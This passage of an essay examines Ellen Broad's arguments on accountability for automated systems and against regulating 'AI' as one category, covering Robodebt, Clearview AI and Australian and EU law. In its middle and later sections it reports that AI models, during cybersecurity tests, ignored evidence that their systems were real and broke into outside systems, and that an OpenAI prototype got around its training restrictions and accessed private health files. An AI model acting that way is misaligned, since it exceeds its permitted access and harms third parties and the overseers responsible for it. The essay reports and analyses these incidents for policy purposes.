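Broad's contrasting example is Opie, a simple touch-screen robot that helps schoolchildren in Ngukurr, in Australia's Northern Territory, learn words and phrases in a local language. Researchers at the University of Queensland developed it with elders and teachers at the Ngukurr Language Centre. The researchers first designed a white silicone robot like those in science fiction, but the community told them not to bring a white robot there.

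The researchers rebuilt Opie in plain board, and the students painted and drew on it. Local people recorded the voices. The Language Centre owned and held all the data. The community decided how to use the robot and eventually let it teach the children directly, while non-Indigenous educators could work only as classroom aides.

Opie and Robodebt both use simple technology, so the sophistication of the software explains little of the difference between them. The people at Ngukurr could reject a design before anyone used it on them, whereas benefit recipients first learned about Robodebt from a demand for money. The comparison is limited because a village school can turn down a robot, but a welfare agency has to recover some genuine overpayments and cannot give the people who owe money a veto over the method. Broad also praised how Opie was made without giving Gaffney any measure of how much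 the children learned.

A national agency could still borrow part of the approach. Sacher and Santow propose requiring agencies to consult the groups most likely to be affected before adopting a system. If Robodebt's designers had done this, a few casual workers could have used their payslips to show them what was wrong with averaging income.

### Technology leaders' warnings

When she wrote the book, Broad was angry with entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, who warned about AI as if they had no part in it. She told Gaffney that they spoke of terrible things AI might do to humanity as though the systems had grown on their own and people could not respond. Some machine-learning researchers did something similar when they regretted that a powerful model could do harm but said that people had to use it now that it existed.

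She compared this with warning a toddler about a knife. A parent keeps the knife out of reach and teaches the child not to touch it, rather than saying that knives can be dangerous and leaving one within reach. Likewise, anyone who believes a technology could do great harm should be working out how to prevent that harm, especially if they are building it.

Warnings can be useful even when they come from people who contribute to the danger, and one company cannot set the rules for its competitors. Broad's complaint applies to those who give warnings and do nothing more. By 2021 she thought the discussion had matured a good deal. Her comparison also depends on a tool doing nothing until somebody picks it up, which is not true of some recent AI systems.

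### When nobody chose the behaviour

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes both a human error and a failure by the models. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They then discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly with their tasks. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, or contrary to its developers' intentions, and found no attempt to conceal it.

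Much of this fits Broad's argument. People decided to test the models' ability to attack computers, told the models it was a simulation and failed to close the connection. If the tests had been properly isolated, the models could not have reached anyone else's systems. But nobody at Anthropic, which trained the models, chose for them to keep going when they had evidence that the systems were real, and the decisions about the tests do not explain why they did.

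In Robodebt, the program did what its designers had specified, so whoever approved the averaging made the mistake. In Anthropic's case, finding the person who misconfigured the test would identify only part of the problem. Fixing the connection would prevent the same accident, but the models might be just as reckless the next time they had internet access, including for ordinary work. Training them to stop would not isolate the next test any better.

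Knowing that a human decided therefore settles less here than in Robodebt. It identifies who must answer, because Anthropic can retrain the models and insist on safer tests, and a model cannot compensate anybody. But it does not fully settle where the fault lies. The law often separates these questions, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence without having been careless itself.

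The case also qualifies Broad's warning about language. Saying that the Robodebt computer raised false debts hides the role of the officials who told it to use averages. But saying that Anthropic's models ignored evidence describes behavior that engineers need to understand and correct, and it is evasive only if the company uses it as a reason not to answer for the damage.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). A developer that runs such a test now can hardly call the danger unforeseeable. It may not be able to predict how a model will respond to evidence that a simulation is real, but it can refuse to start the test until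 somebody has checked the connection.

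## Why Broad wants to stop regulating "AI" as one thing

Any law that holds someone responsible for an automated decision has to define which systems it covers, and Broad thinks "AI" is a poor basis for that definition. In *We need to let go of regulating 'artificial intelligence'*, Broad (2022) said she hoped, and then that she expected, that people would have stopped talking about "AI policy" and "AI regulation" by the end of the decade. The Australian technology news site InnovationAus published the essay on 8 August 2022, less than four months before ChatGPT came out.

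Broad expected more rules and was not asking for less regulation. She thought the requirements would differ for each kind of software and each setting in which people use it.

### The trouble with the word

Broad points out that people use "AI" for search engines, chatbots, spam filters, robots, facial recognition and almost any other new software that automates a task. A spam filter's mistake hides an email, but a facial recognition system's mistake may get somebody arrested, so rules strict enough for police use of facial recognition would be absurd for a spam filter.

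Legislators who try to regulate "AI" as a whole have to argue about what counts as AI and which parts of it are dangerous. Broad feared that this could take a decade, as people objected that a law meant for a few bad actors would also cover harmless products. She thought the delay would help only those who benefit from inaction.

She also cited the Center on Privacy & Technology, a US research group that stopped using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in March 2022. Its director, Emily Tucker, wrote that "AI" had come to "obfuscate, alienate and glamorise" the products it described. According to InnovationAus's report on the essay's launch, the Center attributed the habit of using these terms largely to technology companies' marketing and market power.

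Defining AI is difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a US think tank, contrasts definitions based on human intelligence with those based on technical abilities. A US Defense Department strategy, for example, defines AI as machines' ability to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. That wording can easily be applied to new inventions, but it leaves companies unsure whether their products count. Another influential definition covers machine-based systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, and so could include a fairly simple spreadsheet.

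Still, the European Union (EU) agreed on a definition and passed its AI Act in 2024, three years after the European Commission proposed it. But the definition leaves out some simple systems. During the negotiations, the technology ethicist Joanna Bryson warned that limiting the law to "complex" machine learning could leave some systems without oversight, according to the Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*. The preamble to the final Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt, which divided annual incomes by 26.

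Narrower terms need definitions too. Legislators writing a law on facial recognition have to decide whether it covers a phone that unlocks for its owner as well as a camera that picks strangers out of a crowd. But they can decide by looking at what each device does to people, which is much harder to do for all of AI at once.

### The electricity comparison

Broad draws mainly on the history of electricity to argue that a society can manage without treating a technology as one category. In the 18th century, experimenters learned to store electric charge in a device called a Leyden jar. Enthusiasts later promoted electric shocks as a treatment for blindness, cancer and infected wounds. Investors lost millions, and some people died. Most of the treatments were quackery, but research and safety testing turned a few into real medicine, and electricity eventually made the pacemaker and the bionic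 ear possible.

Electric power had a similar history. Crowds admired it at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, but early electrical equipment electrocuted people and often caught fire. It took several changes, not a single law, to fix this. Electricians, line workers and power plant operators became separate occupations, manufacturers adopted standard plugs and sockets, and governments restrained the monopolies that controlled the grid. Nobody now expects the same rules to cover an electrician wiring a house and an engineer designing a medical device.

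Broad uses this history to answer the common complaint that the rules affecting AI are a patchwork of privacy law, government purchasing rules and much else. She sees the patchwork as a sign that expertise is deepening and spreading, and argues that "trying to pave over this only delays its growth".

Australia's regulation of banking gives her view some support. Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026) reports that the regulator of banks, insurers and retirement funds has reviewed how they handle AI and is finishing a plan to supervise the risks. This regulator already has the knowledge of these businesses and the powers over them that a new AI agency would have to acquire. Australia has also run separate reviews of AI in healthcare law and in medical device software, according to the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*.

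Other parts of the history support Broad's argument less. The Australian state of Victoria's 1998 Electricity Safety Act covers power companies, electricians and electrical equipment, so a general law can evidently sit above specialised rules without replacing them. Electricity also took many decades to become safe, and people died in the meantime.

A patchwork may also result from neglect. A country can supervise its banks expertly while nobody checks the software that landlords use to screen tenants. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the British law that may apply to AI "patchy and confused" and said that no single body coordinates the regulators. It concluded that some people harmed by AI will get no redress.

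### Cybernetics and Clearview AI

Broad uses cybernetics to explain how specialised rules develop. In her account, AI grew out of cybernetics but focused on getting computers to perform tasks, with little concern for the people and surroundings those tasks affect. Cybernetics returns attention to both by tracing feedback. She quotes Genevieve Bell, founder of the School of Cybernetics: "the output of a system becomes its future input".

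Her example is Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company. In early 2020, journalists revealed that it had copied more than three billion photos from social media and other websites without people's consent. It sold police forces around the world access to the photos, which they could search for a match to a stranger's face. The Australian Federal Police had tried the software.

Broad argues that this conduct limited what Clearview could do next. Australia's privacy regulator found that Clearview broke national privacy rules. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. In the United States, Clearview agreed to stop selling to private companies and individuals, though it could keep its police and government customers. Broad expected the effects to spread through the industry, with quality marks for data sets,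 businesses that certify software, and different rules for police, commercial security and private spaces.

Later developments in the case were less encouraging. In October 2023 a UK tribunal overturned the fine, ruling that Clearview's work was outside the regulator's jurisdiction because its customers were foreign law enforcement and government bodies. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling two years later and sent the case back. The Australian regulator announced in August 2024 that it would take no further action, although its original finding stood. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million the following month and said the company's collection held more than 30 billion photos, about ten times the 2020 figure.

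Feedback can amplify behaviour as well as correct it. For example, a larger collection produces more matches, which makes it more useful to police, whose payments can fund further collecting. A government cannot tell from Bell's phrase which effect will be stronger.

One later rule does fit Broad's forecast. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned using AI to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet or CCTV. The ban covers a specific practice, as she wanted, but it is part of a general AI law.

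### Broad's proposals

Broad wanted the Australian government to pay for safety as well as write rules. She proposed expanding existing grant schemes to fund work that makes AI systems safer, more standardised and easier to verify, with priority for high-stakes uses such as facial recognition. She also suggested borrowing the best features of the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

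Broad also proposed expanding education programmes that teach people who manage technology about the real settings where it operates. Her example was from her own employer, the School of Cybernetics. She hoped governments would ban facial recognition in schools and universities, some of which were trying it for lunch purchases and exam supervision.

In *Review of 'Made by Humans'*, Kathy Reid gave the book five stars but wanted a sequel on attempts to standardise machine learning, including the competing frameworks, how far industry had adopted them and what stood in the way. Broad's essay partly answers her by suggesting how to fund such standards and who might certify products. It does not compare the frameworks or explain why a company would adopt one that costs it money.

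Australia has since created a body that does some of what Broad wanted from technology assessment. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption* that the government's AI Safety Institute would look for coming risks and lend technical expertise to departments and regulators. Unlike the US office, the institute serves the government rather than the legislature. In October 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended an ongoing inquiry into AI, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

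### One model behind many products

Broad's argument works best for products with one main purpose. General-purpose models, which spread soon after she wrote the essay, do not have one. The same language model may answer patients' questions for a hospital, sort CVs for a supermarket and help a child with homework.

Suppose organisations in health, employment and education use the same model, and it often misunderstands people who write in a particular dialect. If the law covers only how models are used, each sector's regulator has to discover the fault separately and can act only against the organisation using the model. A hospital can add checks or stop using the model, but it usually cannot retrain it. The model's maker can retrain it, and that one repair could help all three sectors.

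Two British parliamentary committees have raised parts of this problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) distinguishes frontier AI (the most capable models) from conventional tools because frontier AI can serve many purposes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that large developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to find the risks.

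The EU AI Act puts some duties on the makers of general-purpose models. The original proposal mainly regulated particular uses, such as hiring and policing, and legislators added a chapter on these models during the negotiations. Since August 2025, the makers of new models have had to document how the models work and explain their abilities and limits to businesses that build on them. The makers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

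Makers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The maker must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce serious risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These duties are the same whether a hospital or a supermarket uses the model.

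Broad could reply that power stations and kettles are both electrical but have different rules. Her essay already describes electricity as infrastructure, an input for devices and a service. On this view, a general-purpose model is like the power station and the homework app is like the kettle. General-purpose models are also a much narrower category than AI, so a law about them need not treat all AI as one thing.

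This is a good reply, but accepting it means accepting that rules about particular uses are not enough, since a power station has to be safe whatever people plug in. The comparison is also incomplete. A kettle manufacturer can design for a known voltage, but a business that builds on a language model cannot get an equally exact description of what the model will write, and the maker may later change the model. The business therefore needs far more information and help from its supplier than the kettle manufacturer does.

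In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and broke into private files on an Australian health statistics portal, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day. No hospital, employer or school had deployed the model, so rules for those organisations would not have applied. A reporting duty could only have applied to OpenAI. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told the parliamentary committee that the company would support mandatory reporting, Xinhua reports.

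### Australia's options

In November 2024 an Australian Senate committee recommended roughly the kind of law Broad had argued against. iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* describes the committee's main proposal as dedicated legislation for high-risk uses of AI across the economy, with an open-ended list of examples. Limiting the law to high-risk uses would have excluded the spam filter, but the committee also wanted the list to include general-purpose models, which are technologies rather than uses. Tools from Meta, Google and OpenAI would have counted as high-risk, according to AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright 'pirates'*, even though many people use them for trivial tasks.

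An alternative is technology-neutral regulation, which applies to a harm or activity whatever technology is involved. A ban on discrimination in hiring, for instance, applies whether an employer chooses candidates using a manager's judgement, a spreadsheet or a language model. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, favoured relying on existing laws of this kind and recommended against mandatory guardrails for AI.

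The following month, the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute and the e61 Institute made a more interventionist case for technology-neutral rules. They preferred such rules to both a permissive approach and tight control of companies' use of AI, but they did not want the government to be passive. Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute warned that passivity would leave harms unaddressed without raising productivity much.

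Technology-neutral law avoids having to define AI and can cover simple automation. Broad's proposal is slightly different because she wants to divide AI into smaller technologies and settings. A ban on facial recognition in schools, for example, has to name the technology. A country could use both methods, with a general law against discrimination and a specific ban where that law is too slow or too vague.

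In early 2026 the government's position was close to Broad's. Charlton said it had not introduced one Act to cover all AI because it wanted every existing agency to take responsibility for AI in its own field. He said that a central authority might duplicate the agencies' work or give them an excuse to neglect it, and that such an Act "could be out of date the moment it gets passed". He also compared AI to electricity, but to make a point about productivity.

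The policy changed on 15 July 2026, when the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* announced a new Office of AI and a set of Australian Standards for AI, which the government expects to put into law in early 2027. White & Case called this a reversal of the earlier reliance on voluntary standards and existing law. Much of the announcement was about large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full connection costs and save water. The government also promised that companies would not train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control.

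After the OpenAI breach, the government announced further duties for developers of frontier models. Lexie White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would have to strengthen security, allow independent evaluations, publish safety frameworks and report incidents promptly. A new AI safety regulator could impose penalties. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* reports that the duties will be part of the same Standards legislation.

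Broad's complaint applies very well to a single AI package that covers water use, songwriters' rights and models that break into government websites. These problems need different experts and have little in common as legal questions. The frontier duties are fairly specific, though, since they cover a specified group of developers and particular dangers.

They also address a weakness in the electricity comparison. Electrical safety rules mostly followed fires and electrocutions, which makes them a poor model for a danger that a government may get only one chance to prevent. In another speech, Charlton separated the familiar work of consumer protection from frontier risks, where undeniable evidence may arrive too late to act on.

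The patchwork is still growing alongside the planned Standards. Fraser (2026) lists the safety priorities ministers announced in July, including a duty of care for digital services, privacy reform, workplace safety, and companies' use of surveillance to set prices. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made more than 40 recommendations in late November, none of which is yet law.

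### Talk of "AI regulation" by 2030

Broad's prediction about language looks likely to be wrong, with about three years left until 2030. Since she made it, the EU has passed an AI Act, and Australia has created an AI Safety Institute and an Office of AI, promised an AI safety regulator, and held two parliamentary inquiries with "artificial intelligence" in their titles. The breaches of 2026 gave politicians more reason to use the term.

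The history of electricity was not strong evidence that the word "AI" would disappear. More than 250 years after the Leyden jar, governments still have energy ministers and electricity laws, because some problems, such as keeping the grid running, affect everybody who uses electricity. Even so, electricians and medical engineers have their own vocabularies and rules.

Her expectation of a more precise vocabulary has proved more accurate. Lawmakers now write separate duties for general-purpose models, frontier models and automated decisions, although they usually group them under "AI". A small business that sees a headline about Australia's "mandatory AI safeguards" has to read further to learn that the duties announced in November apply to developers of frontier models.
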